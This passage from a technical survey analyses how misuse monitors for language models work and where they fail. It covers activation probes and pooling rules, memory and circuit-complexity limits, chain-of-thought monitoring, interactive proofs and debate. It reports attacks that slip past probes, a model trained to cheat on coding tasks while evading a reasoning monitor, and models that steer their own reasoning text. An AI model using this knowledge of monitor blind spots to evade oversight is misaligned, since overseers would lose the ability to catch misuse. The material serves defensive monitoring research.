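| Trained with attention, used with maximum | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
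| Selected rolling probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

The mean probe failed as the calculation predicts. Attention can in principle avoid dilution by giving harmful tokens more weight, but the weight needed grows with prompt length. For 50 harmful tokens to get half of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, each needs 19 times the weight of a harmless token. In a million-token prompt, each needs about 20,000 times the weight. Training on short prompts doesn't require a probe to learn such a large difference. The attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.34% of long attacks, so the failure of the one trained on short prompts came from its training data rather than its form.

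The probes that used a maximum had the opposite problem, because a threshold set on short prompts is too low for long ones. If tokens are independent, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate at 10,000 tokens has a 63% rate at a million. Adding heads makes this worse, because each head's expected highest noise score rises by about one standard deviation between those lengths, and the probe sums these increases.

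The selected probe's false alarm rate rose much less, from 0.7% to 1.23%. With 100 times as many independent chances for a false alarm, the rate would have risen to about 50%, so the scores in harmless code must be far from independent or have few extreme values after averaging.

Training on long prompts worked slightly better overall but cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the training chips' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. They also used AlphaEvolve, an automated search program, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The search independently produced maximum-based pooling, and its final design missed 4.76% of long attacks. This result is weaker evidence that short training data is enough, because the search used results on some long prompts as feedback.

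Even with better pooling, the selected probe missed about a quarter of attacks that built up over several turns, and about four in ten of those that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories. Passing uncertain cases to a larger model reduced the overall error, but no method came close to stopping every attack. Each message in a multi-turn attack may look harmless by itself, so there may be no short run of high-scoring tokens for any pooling rule to find.

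### Evidence spread across the text

The mean and attention rules work better than the maximum for some properties. Suppose a property raises the probe's score on each of a conversation's 1,000 tokens by 0.2 standard deviations. The mean shifts by 0.2 · √1,000, or 6.3 of its own standard deviations, and detects the property almost every time. The maximum, at a 5% false-positive rate, detects it 11% of the time.

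McKenzie and colleagues found this pattern when they trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. The conversations had at most 4,000 tokens. The mean, attention and self-weighted probes did best, while the maximum and a rolling mean over 40 tokens did worse on most datasets. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires context from every token. The maximum and rolling mean did almost as well as the best probes on one set of medical dialogues, possibly because a few specific words there revealed the stakes.

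A developer has to know how the evidence is distributed across a conversation before choosing a rule for combining it. Short windows are better for detecting a malware request buried in a codebase, and an average is better for detecting a conversation's general subject. Running both kinds of probe takes little extra compute, but each needs a stricter threshold to keep the combined false-positive rate the same.

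### What a fixed memory cannot compare

All six rules store a fixed amount of information between tokens, however long the conversation gets. This mathematically limits what they can detect without relying on the watched model.

Suppose the first half of an agent's session marks some of n files as confidential. In the second half the agent emails files to outsiders, and a monitor should raise an alarm if any of them was marked. This is the set disjointness problem, which asks whether two sets have an item in common. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, gives a short proof that leads to a limit on any monitor that reads such a session once with s bits of memory:

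1. There are 2^n possible sets of confidential files, but the memory has only 2^s possible states.
2. If s is less than n, two different sets leave the memory in the same state at the halfway point.
3. Some file is in one of these sets but not the other. Suppose the agent emails only that file.
4. The monitor gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

The monitor therefore needs at least n bits of memory. Letting it make random choices does not help much. Roughgarden shows that being right with probability 2/3 on every input still takes memory proportional to n. Extra computing power does not help at all, because the proof puts no limit on the work done per token. *Repeat After Me* (2024) makes the same point about a similar bound for copying text, which limits only the memory that depends on the input, not the number of learned parameters.

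This is a worst-case limit, but a similar argument gives an average-case one. Suppose each file is confidential with probability ½ and the agent emails one file at random. A memory of s bits can hold at most s bits of information about the n marks, or s/n per file on average. This limits the monitor's accuracy to at most

½ + √(0.35 · s/n).

An attention probe with 10 heads stores 20 numbers, or 640 bits at 32 bits each. With 64,000 files, a text monitor limited to that much memory would be right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

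*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) uses set disjointness to prove that a recurrent network must have a state of at least N/(2p) numbers, each with p bits, to look up earlier items in an input of length N. For a million items and 16-bit numbers, that is 31,250 numbers.

The proof rules out only a fixed-size state that works for sessions of any length. Memory that grows with the input can still take little space and compute. One bit for each of 64,000 files takes 8 kilobytes, and looking up a file takes a few operations. A developer who knows this comparison matters can write an ordinary program to make it.

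Reading the text more than once also helps when one of the sets is small. *Just read twice* (2024) shows that a recurrent model that reads the input once needs memory proportional to the larger set, while some that read it twice need memory proportional only to the smaller one. If the agent emailed five files, the monitor could record those five on the first pass and check for their marks on the second. But a monitor that must stop an email before it is sent can't wait for the session to end.

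### Comparisons the model has already made

An activation probe can often avoid the memory limit because the model it monitors does not have a fixed-size memory. A standard transformer keeps vectors for every earlier token. When a file's name appears again, an attention head compares the current token's vector with all the earlier ones. If the head gives a high weight to the place where the file was marked confidential, it can copy that information into the current token's activations.

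The probe then needs no memory of the file. If a layer represents "the agent is emailing a confidential file" along one direction, a linear probe can read it from a single token, and taking the maximum score across tokens is enough to preserve the detection until the end of the session. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (2024) proves that recurrent networks whose memory grows more slowly than the input cannot do several retrieval tasks, but that adding a single transformer layer makes them expressive enough to do them.

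How probes combine evidence across a long conversation depends on the design of the watched model. Some models save memory by replacing attention with recurrent layers or by restricting it to recent tokens. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that, for one recall task, purely recurrent models need a state that grows with the number of different items, while pure transformers need working memory proportional to the length of the text. If the watched model has too little memory to connect two distant events, a probe cannot find the connection in the model's activations.

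Even a model with full attention may not have checked whether a file it was told to email was confidential, or traced the effects of a script it copied. If the file's confidentiality markings appear in one conversation and the model emails the file in another, the model never sees both together, so a monitor that needs to connect them has to keep its own records.

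## Language models as monitors: one pass compared with written reasoning

A text monitor that is itself a transformer is not limited to a fixed-size memory, so, like the model it watches, it can connect a file's confidentiality marking to an email sent thousands of tokens later. It can give its verdict after a single forward pass, for example by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next token, or it can write a chain of thought first, which is slower. The number of sequential steps in one pass depends only on the number of layers, however long the conversation is, so a single-pass monitor probably cannot detect some properties.

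### Why a shallow circuit can simulate one pass

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that TC0 circuits, which have a fixed depth and may use majority gates, can simulate one forward pass of a transformer. They assumed a fixed number of layers and about log n bits for each stored number, where n is the number of tokens. The bit limit is realistic, since log₂ n is about 20 for a million tokens and deployed models usually store activations in 16 bits or fewer. David Chiang later extended the result to numbers whose length in bits grows as a power of n.

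The part of a layer that depends on the length of the text is attention. For each token i, an attention head computes a score a_ij for every earlier token j and returns a weighted average of those tokens' vectors v_j:

Σ_j e^(a_ij) v_j / Σ_j e^(a_ij).

In outline, a circuit computes this in fixed depth as follows:

1. Products, quotients and exponentials each involve only one or two short numbers, so the circuit can look up the results in tables. Two numbers of c log₂ n bits have n^(2c) possible combinations. A table needs one AND gate for each combination and one OR gate for each bit of the result.
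2. To add n numbers, the circuit lines them up in binary and counts the ones in each column with threshold gates. That leaves only about log n short numbers, which a few more layers of gates can add.
3. The circuit does this for all tokens at once, so longer texts make it wider but no deeper.
4. A model with L layers needs L copies of this circuit, one after another, which is still a fixed depth.

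AC0 is not enough for the second step, because a circuit that can add n bits can also compute their majority, which AC0 circuits cannot do. The resulting circuits are very large, but their size is polynomial in n, as TC0 requires.

If TC0 and NC1 are different classes, no transformer, however wide, can compose arbitrarily long lists of permutations of five items in one pass, so one pass isn't always enough to follow a document through the five-file script described earlier.

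Even so, the proof guarantees only that every fixed depth fails at some length, and that length may be very large. A model can compose permutations in pairs, then compose the results in pairs, so that k rounds cover 2^k lines of the script. A 32-layer model that used two layers for each round could in principle handle 65,536 lines in one pass.

### The two-chain problem

Suppose an agent makes six transfers between bank accounts, and each account passes on all the money it receives. The log lists the transfers in no useful order:

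2→6, 7→1, 8→2, 1→5, 6→4, 3→7.

Suppose a monitor has to find where the money from account 3 ended up. The transfers form two chains, 3→7→1→5 and 8→2→6→4, so the answer is account 5. The monitor can narrow the answer to accounts 4 and 5 in one pass, because only those accounts receive money without sending any. Guessing between them is right half the time, and doing better requires connecting the transfers.

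*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* studies this task with two chains of n items each. It proves that if TC0 and NC1 are different, for any fixed number of layers there is a chain length and a way of choosing the starting points for which every one-pass transformer with that many layers has an error rate above some positive constant. This is stronger than a worst-case limit because the errors make up a fixed share of the inputs. But the theorem does not give the chain length or the size of that share. The result also covers models that write a constant number of reasoning tokens before answering.

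The proof converts the problem of composing permutations of five items into the question of whether item u comes before item v on a single path, then converts that question into the two-chain task. One way to do the second conversion is to make two copies of the path and cross the links that leave v, so that each leads into the other copy. A chain that starts at u in the first copy then ends in the second copy if u comes before v, and in the first copy if u comes after v. TC0 circuits can do both conversions, so a one-pass transformer that always solved the two-chain task would put permutation composition in TC0.

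### What a model could compute but does not learn

Parity is in TC0, so the theorems above do not rule out a transformer that computes it in one pass, and David Chiang and Peter Cholak designed one. But *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that trained transformers consistently struggle to learn parity on long inputs. This is a training failure in the terms of the first section.

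Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin explained it in 2024 using sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function on a given string is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of length N. For parity, every flip changes the answer, so the average is N. For majority, a flip matters only when the count is nearly tied, and the average is about √(2N/π). For a function that checks whether any bit is 1, the average is N/2^(N−1). With 1,000 bits, the three averages are 1,000, about 25 and practically zero.

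Hahn and Rofin proved that if a function's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length N, a transformer can represent it only at a very sharp minimum of the training loss, where tiny changes to the weights make the predictions much worse. Gradient descent rarely finds such a minimum on long inputs. A chain of thought makes the minimum much less sharp because each written step depends on only a few earlier tokens.

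Most misuse properties are probably far less sensitive than parity. Changing one random word seldom changes whether a conversation is a request for malware. Properties that depend on the exact result of a long script or calculation are more concerning. In the two-chain example, changing the transfer 7→1 to 7→2 would make the money that starts in account 3 end up in account 4 instead of account 5. A model trained to recognize such properties in one pass may do well on short examples and fail on long ones, so developers need to test it at the lengths it will handle.

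### Writing out the steps

A chain of thought removes the fixed limit on sequential steps because every token the monitor writes becomes input to another forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that a transformer allowed to write a polynomial number of tokens can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, roughly by writing down the computer's steps one after another.

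*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* gives a single-layer construction for the two-chain task. The attention head finds the transfer that starts at the most recently written account, and the model writes that transfer's destination. Starting from account 3, it writes 7, then 1, then 5. Each step requires at most one lookup, however long the chain is.

However, a model can reach the correct answer through inefficient reasoning. The same paper constructs a one-layer model that usually steps backward along the chain and only occasionally forward. It almost always reaches the right end eventually, but its chain of thought can be arbitrarily long. Training that rewards only the final answer does not directly distinguish between the two models.

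The paper nonetheless proves that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, reinforcement learning finds the direct method in polynomial time if enough training examples are short, meaning that they start near the end of a chain. The trained model also handles longer chains than it trained on. If almost all examples are long, the model's behavior barely changes even after exponentially many steps, because it almost never benefits from a partly correct method. Experiments with Qwen models on mathematics problems were consistent with this. A developer training a monitor to reason about long scripts should therefore include short ones, even if short scripts will be rare in use.

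### How much reasoning a problem takes

Amiri and colleagues proved lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought without relying on any conjecture about TC0. They studied transformers with hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score instead of averaging over many. In such a model, every chain of thought for the parity of N bits must have a length at least proportional to N. The proof adapts the random restrictions that give lower bounds for AC0:

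1. For a model with L layers and H heads per layer, it is possible to fix some of the input bits so that each activation depends on at most c of the others. The number c does not grow with N, and a constant share of the bits stays free.
2. Fixing at most c · H · L more bits for each reasoning token determines every token in the chain of thought, and therefore the answer.
3. If the chain of thought is much shorter than N, some bits are still free at this point, but changing them no longer affects the answer. For parity this is impossible, since every free bit matters.

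The bound is weak for models of realistic size. With 32 layers and 32 heads, c · H · L is at least 1,024, so for a million bits the lower bound is below 1,000 reasoning tokens.

The experiments suggest that models need much more written reasoning. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits to write the running parity after every k-th bit. The models succeeded only when k was about three or less. Writing dots instead of running parities helped much less, even with many more dots than input bits, so the content of the reasoning matters as well as its length. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, also wrote chains of thought that grew at least in proportion to the input's length.

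The same theory covers properties that a program can track with a fixed number of states as it reads the text once. If such a property is in AC0, a hard-attention transformer can decide it without any reasoning. Otherwise, the required chain of thought grows in proportion to the text. Such a transformer therefore needs no reasoning to decide whether the agent opened a protected file at some point, but it needs a chain of thought proportional to the text to decide whether a document is in file A after a series of swaps. Amiri and colleagues also found that multiplying numbers, finding a median and deciding whether two points in a network are connected require a chain of thought that grows at least linearly with the input.

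These bounds do not apply directly to ordinary transformers, whose softer attention can average over the whole text. Amiri and colleagues argue that hard attention is a reasonable model because many heads in real language models focus on only a few positions.

### What the extra tokens cost

The 4-billion-parameter text monitor from the first section uses about 8 billion FLOPs to write a token, plus the computation needed to attend to earlier tokens. Suppose it reads a 100,000-token conversation containing a script with 10,000 swaps. Reading the conversation takes about 800 trillion FLOPs. Writing one token per swap adds 80 trillion, or 10%, and writing one for every three swaps adds about 3%.

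The delay from written reasoning is a bigger problem than the amount of computation. A monitor can process all the tokens it reads in parallel, but it has to write its own tokens one by one. At 100 tokens per second, 10,000 reasoning tokens take 100 seconds, which is too long if the script can't run until the monitor approves it. A monitor that can run code would do better to write a short program that tracks the swaps than to work through the script in words.

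Written reasoning adds proportionally more compute when exchanges are short. A monitor that writes 500 tokens of reasoning about every 1,000-token exchange uses 50% more compute than one that only reads. Most of that reasoning is about exchanges that are obviously harmless. If the monitored model has already written out its reasoning, the monitor may be able to check those steps instead of producing new ones.

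### Many short answers instead of one long one

On problems with many dependent steps, developers cannot avoid the delay by running many short chains of thought in parallel and taking a majority vote. Mirtaheri and colleagues consider a network with two separate parts, where the model has to determine which one of two targets is connected to a starting point. They prove that a majority vote over any polynomial number of constant-length chains is at most about 50% accurate, while one chain of polynomial length can always solve the problem. Voting over TC0 circuits adds only one majority gate, so the whole system is still in TC0. The result assumes that TC0 does not contain every problem solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory, which is a weaker assumption than TC0 ≠ NC1.

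To study longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which each reasoning step looks up the neighbors of one point. On two separate paths of length L, L − 1 lookups always give the right answer, but (L − 2)/2 or fewer are no better than a coin flip. For paths of length 100, those thresholds are 99 and 49 lookups. With 49 or fewer, what the model finds fits both answers equally well, so combining more runs of the same length doesn't help.

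A second example shows that short chains can fail even when they are long enough to contain the right path. At each of d intersections in a row, the model has to choose between a route of length l and one of length 2l without knowing which is shorter. The shortest path has length ld, but a typical attempt takes about 1.5ld steps. With 400 intersections and a budget of 1.2ld lookups, the theorem limits the probability of a correct answer to about 50.0006%. A majority vote would need over a billion such runs to reach two-thirds accuracy. With twice the budget, 2.4ld lookups, a single run succeeds at least 99.96% of the time.

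Real models can do things that this simplified model can't, such as making several lookups in one pass. But experiments on similar networks showed the same pattern, both with small transformers and with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Over some range of lengths, slightly shortening the chain of thought greatly increased the number of votes needed to keep the same accuracy.

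### Comparing every pair of documents

The limits so far concern sequential steps, but in 2024 Josh Alman and Hantao Yu proved a conditional limit on total computation. It applies to finding the most similar pair among n documents, which a monitor might need to do if an attacker spread parts of the same project across many files. Under a standard hypothesis, no algorithm can do this in time n^(2−ε) for any fixed ε > 0. A transformer can do it because attention compares every token with every earlier one, which takes quadratic time, but monitors that replace attention with a recurrent state to save compute cannot do it if the hypothesis holds.

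The proof relies on the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, the problem is to decide whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second have no 1 in the same position. If each vector records which words a document contains, such a pair has no words in common. This becomes a search for similar documents if every document in the first list has the same number of distinct words and each document in the second is replaced with the words it lacks. A pair that had no words in common then has the greatest possible overlap.

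Until recently, the main evidence for the quadratic bound was the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about logic puzzles. A much faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors would have refuted SETH. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 also refuted SETH. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, then used AI to refute another conjecture that had supported the bound for somewhat longer vectors.

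The bound may still be true because, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity, the failure of SETH does not make its consequences false. The new algorithms are not known to solve orthogonal vectors substantially faster, and the best existing algorithm is only slightly faster than checking all pairs (Chukhin, 2026, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*). Chukhin also proves, without relying on an unproven hypothesis, that AND/OR circuits of fixed depth need at least n^(2−ε) gates when the vectors' length is a large enough power of log n. That proof does not cover circuits with majority gates, so it does not apply to transformers. The limit on monitors now depends on the orthogonal vectors conjecture itself, which has less support than it did when Alman and Yu published their result.

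Quadratic time is also feasible at many practical scales. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs. If a 1,000-number vector represents each document, comparing all the pairs takes about 10^15 FLOPs, as much as the 4-billion-parameter monitor uses to read 125,000 tokens. Even for a billion documents, the comparisons take about 10^12 FLOPs per document, the same as reading 125 tokens of each. This is much less compute than a text monitor uses, although far more than a linear probe uses on documents of ordinary length. The bound applies to the worst case, so faster search methods can still work well on typical documents.

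### Filters with less computing power than the model

A more general limit applies to any filter that uses much less computation than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no efficient outside filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

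Filters fail completely on those models, but the theorem proves only that such models exist. It does not establish how often ordinary training produces one, or what share of real attacks would get past a filter. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Their example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, that stole more than $60 million. This is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, especially if an attacker could have influenced the model's training, but it is not evidence that filters miss most attacks on the models now in use. Developers have to measure how many attacks filters miss on those models.

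The cryptographic assumption could also turn out to be false. The main theorem requires puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, and the best-known candidate is insecure if someone can factor large numbers efficiently. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) predicts that AI will find algorithms that break some of the cryptosystems now in use, but he doesn't specify which. If this candidate were broken, the proof would need another one, but filters would not necessarily become reliable.

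Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals. Their theorem covers filters that have access to the prompt but not the activations, so it does not apply to probes, which may be able to detect a hidden request in the activations once the model has decoded it.

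## What a weak monitor can check when the model shows its steps

A monitor that is too weak to compute a property can sometimes check the watched model's written computation of it. For example, a long two-file script destroys the protected document if it has an even number of swaps. Small AC0 circuits cannot tell whether the number is even, but a circuit of depth two can check this if the model writes the running parity beside each line.

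### Checking a record one step at a time

Let x_i be 1 if line i swaps the files, and let p_i be the parity that the model records after line i. The record is correct if p₁ = x₁ and every later line satisfies

p_i = p_{i−1} + x_i (mod 2).

The four-line script below has two swaps, so it destroys the document. A model could hide this only by ending its record with a 1.

| Line | x | Correct record | False record |
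|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The false record breaks the rule on line 3, where 1 + 1 should give 0. If every step followed the rule, the last parity would be right, so a record with a false result always contains at least one step that breaks the rule.

Each check after the first reads three bits, and four of their eight combinations break the rule, so four AND gates can catch any error. One OR gate then raises the alarm if any check fails or the final parity is 0. A 40-line script needs 158 AND gates, compared with about 550 billion without the record.

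The script with five files can be checked the same way if the model records the files' arrangement after each line. *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth* (Beyersdorff, Datta et al., 2013) uses this idea for a family of such problems. Each check reads one line and the arrangements before and after it, although even TC0 circuits probably cannot compute the final arrangement from the script alone.

AC0 circuits can check a record of any polynomial-time computation. Theorists model a program as a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Suppose the record is a table with one row for the state of the tape after each step. The machine changes only the cell it is reading and then moves by at most one cell, so each entry depends on only three entries in the row above. A circuit can check all the entries at once. *Small Depth Proof Systems* (2013) notes that this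 method works for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify even when they are hard to find.

A record of the model's steps reduces the depth of the monitor's work, but not always the total amount. A program that takes T steps on m cells produces a table with T · m entries, so checking them all can take more work than running the program. Checking a random sample takes less work but can miss rare errors. If one step in a million is wrong, a monitor that checks 10,000 random steps finds it only 1% of the time.

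The monitor also has to know which program the model was supposed to run, and it can only check a formally defined property, such as the document's final location. No rule about neighboring cells can determine whether a request is harmful. Gaps in the record increase the computation needed for each check. If the model writes the parity only after every tenth line, each check takes 2,048 AND gates at depth two. Checking across a gap of 38 lines takes 550 billion, as many as checking the whole 40-line script without a record.

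### Questioning a stronger model

An interactive proof lets a weak verifier check a computation with much less work by asking a stronger prover random questions. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) describes such a protocol for computations written as layered circuits of additions and multiplications modulo a prime. The prover states the output, which is a sum over gates in the layer below, and the verifier tests that sum with a method called sum-check.

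Suppose the sum adds up a polynomial g over all 2^20 settings of 20 bits:

1. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable, g₁(X). It should equal the sum of g over the other 19 bits when the first variable is X.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) equals the stated sum. If the stated sum is false, the prover has to send a false g₁ to pass.
3. The verifier picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify g₁(r) in the same way, with 19 variables left. If the polynomials have degree two, a false g₁ agrees with the true one at no more than two points, so the prover almost certainly has another false value to defend.
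4. After 20 rounds, the verifier needs only one value of g.

If r can take about 2^61 values, the chance that a false sum passes all 20 rounds is below one in 10^16. The last value of g depends on values in the next layer down, so the verifier repeats the process there. A false value in one layer almost certainly leads to a false value in the next (*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing*, 2025). At the bottom layer, the verifier computes the value directly from the input.

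For a circuit of size S and depth d with n inputs, the verifier's time is n times a polynomial in d and log S, and the prover's time is polynomial in S. An honest prover always convinces the verifier, while a dishonest one succeeds at most half the time, even with unlimited computing power. Repeating the protocol 20 times reduces that chance to about one in a million. The circuit must have a short description, because the verifier doesn't have time to read it gate by gate.

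Neural networks seem well suited to proofs of this kind, since they have few layers compared with their size, but they use rounded arithmetic, and a dishonest prover could exploit the tolerance for rounding at every step. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a protocol that always accepts an output within a small distance of the exact one and rejects, with high probability, any output beyond a larger distance. In principle, a weak device could use such a protocol to confirm that a large classifier gave a conversation a certain score, but not that the classifier judged the conversation correctly.

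Human judgment is harder to include. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs fail if the computation can consult a black box, such as a person. If the result depends on every answer the person gives, the verifier has to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that the verifier can check fewer answers if the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers change. In one of their protocols the verifier checks on the order of 1/ε answers, or about 100 for ε = 1%, ignoring constants. That protocol is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time.

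### Setting two models against each other

Debate uses a second model to find the error. In the simplest protocol from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, one model writes out the whole computation, the second model flags a step as wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. The verifier can question separate copies of each model, which makes it harder for a model to change its answers.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the verifier needs to read at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of two-input gates in a circuit for the problem. For a script with a million lines, that is about 23 bits, of which 20 give the location of the alleged error and three give the values there. No verifier can do much better, because any function that depends on all n input bits requires reading about log₂ n bits. These results assume that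 the debaters have unlimited computing power.

The table compares the resources each protocol needs, leaving out constants. T is the number of steps in the computation, and l is the length of a question to the human judge.

| Protocol | Verifier's cost | Honest model's cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof (Goldwasser and colleagues) | n · poly(d, log S) | poly(S) | True outputs always pass; false ones pass at most half the time |
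| Debate, consistent judge | l log T, including a fixed number of judgments | T log T | The honest side always wins |
| Debate, judge whose answers vary | K² + l log T, including K² judgments | K² T log T | The honest side wins at least 60% of the time |

K measures how sensitive the result is to the judge. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by at most Kδ. The protocol saves judgments only if K is well below √T.

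Debate can still need a lot of compute when the verifier needs little, because it requires a second model that is strong enough to find the first one's errors and that examines the full record. Chen and colleagues also object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful.

Some debates avoid a full record by having one model split its answer into smaller claims and its opponent choose one to dispute, repeating this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. But a dishonest model can split an easy question into hard ones. For example, it could say that the product of two huge primes is itself prime, divide the possible factors into intervals, and claim that no interval contains a factor. The opponent can quickly test that the number is not prime, but to identify the false claim it has to find a factor, which may be infeasible.

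In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) instead have the opponent assign a probability to each smaller claim. The first model earns a reward only if it correctly identifies a probability as too high or too low, so it gains nothing from a flaw that neither model can find. If the models' strategies reach an equilibrium, the first model answers nearly all questions correctly, provided it can answer all the smaller claims and its arguments are stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if errors of probability at most δ in each smaller claim change the conclusion with probability at most ρδ.

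The protocol saves work only if ρ is much smaller than the number of claims in each split. In the parity script, an error in either half changes the result, so ρ = 2 for a split into two. The computation the opponent needs grows as ρ^(2(d+1)) over d rounds. A million lines require 20 rounds, which makes the factor more than 4 trillion. This kind of debate is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence than to long exact calculations.

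### Why ordinary reasoning text is different

A chain of thought resembles a record of a computation, but no fixed program or rule determines each step from the previous ones. It can leave steps out or give false reasons. A model may have to write down intermediate results to follow a long script, but it doesn't have to explain why it chose to run the script.

An outside monitor may not have access to the full text of a model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. A summary can omit the hesitations and corrections that a monitor would need.

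*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability. Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects the internal computation that produced the output. A behavior is monitorable for a given class of monitors if such a monitor can detect it from the text or the response more accurately than a simple baseline on new cases. The parity record shows why these differ. If every step is correct, the result is correct, even if the model reached it in some other way and wrote the record afterward.

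Monitors can also fail when they have all the information they need. Li and colleagues had three models analyze code for security flaws, then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. It graded 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses correctly, while always choosing the most common grade would have scored 53%. Across the analyses from all three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. An independent expert with the same materials agreed with the original human grades much more often than the jury did. More faithful reasoning would not fix this, since the jury could not judge the material it already had.

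In a second experiment, prompts included a hint that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. In all 22 test cases, a monitor correctly identified whether the hint had swayed the model. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the result is not evidence that the reasoning text helped. Seven attempts to locate the hint's effect inside the model failed, so the faithfulness of the model's reasoning remained unverified.

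OpenAI argues that faithfulness matters only to the extent that it affects monitorability, because a monitor can fill in obvious steps that the text omits and because faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure.

### How much monitors detect in practice

Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found in December 2025 that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. They also found that a weak monitor detects more when it uses more compute for its own reasoning, and that the gain is larger when the monitor can read the watched model's chain of thought.

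Some tests of monitors change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change affected the model's answer. But a model's answers also vary at random, so some answers that match the hint would have occurred without it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, the usual detection rate is an upper bound on the share of answers caused by the hint that the monitor detects. OpenAI has since started filtering out test cases in which random variation dominates.

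*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker et al., 2026) tested what happens when developers train a model to reason more briefly. A language model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 on each of two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025): whether a person could follow it, and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same output. After 200 steps of this training, GPT-OSS-120B's combined score on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

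Anwar and colleagues then rewarded each chain of thought for making the model's output more likely than the other chains for the same prompt did. They also penalized the model for changing which outputs followed a given chain, to discourage it from inventing a private code. This method recovered 56% of the lost score while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

In a second test, Anwar and colleagues measured detection directly. They started with a small Qwen model they had trained to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor of its reasoning.

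| Further training | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informative reasoning, with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Informative reasoning, without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Rewarding length alone produced chains of thought about as long as training with the penalty did, but the monitor's recall was only 3.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the content of the chains of thought rather than their length. Even after training with the penalty, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating at the lower false-positive rate.

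Emmons and colleagues found that frontier models' reasoning was easy to follow and nearly complete by default in 2025, but they warn that these results do not replace tests on models that are trying to evade a monitor. Evasion may be getting easier. Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, controlled its chain of thought as instructed in 60.9% of tests, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In March, The Decoder reported a rate of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on reasoning 10,000 characters long, though the tests may not be comparable.

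Astra's written reasoning is also harder to follow than its predecessor's, according to Forkast. The model uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs some of its layers repeatedly before writing a token. This lets it take more sequential steps internally and write down fewer intermediate results that a text monitor could check.

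## How much coverage each unit of compute buys in misuse detection

A developer can combine a probe and a language model in a cascade. The first stage uses little compute to score every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others have measured how much misuse such systems catch and how much compute they use.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

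Let c₁ be the first stage's cost per exchange, c₂ the second stage's cost, and f the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. The average cost is

C = c₁ + f · c₂.

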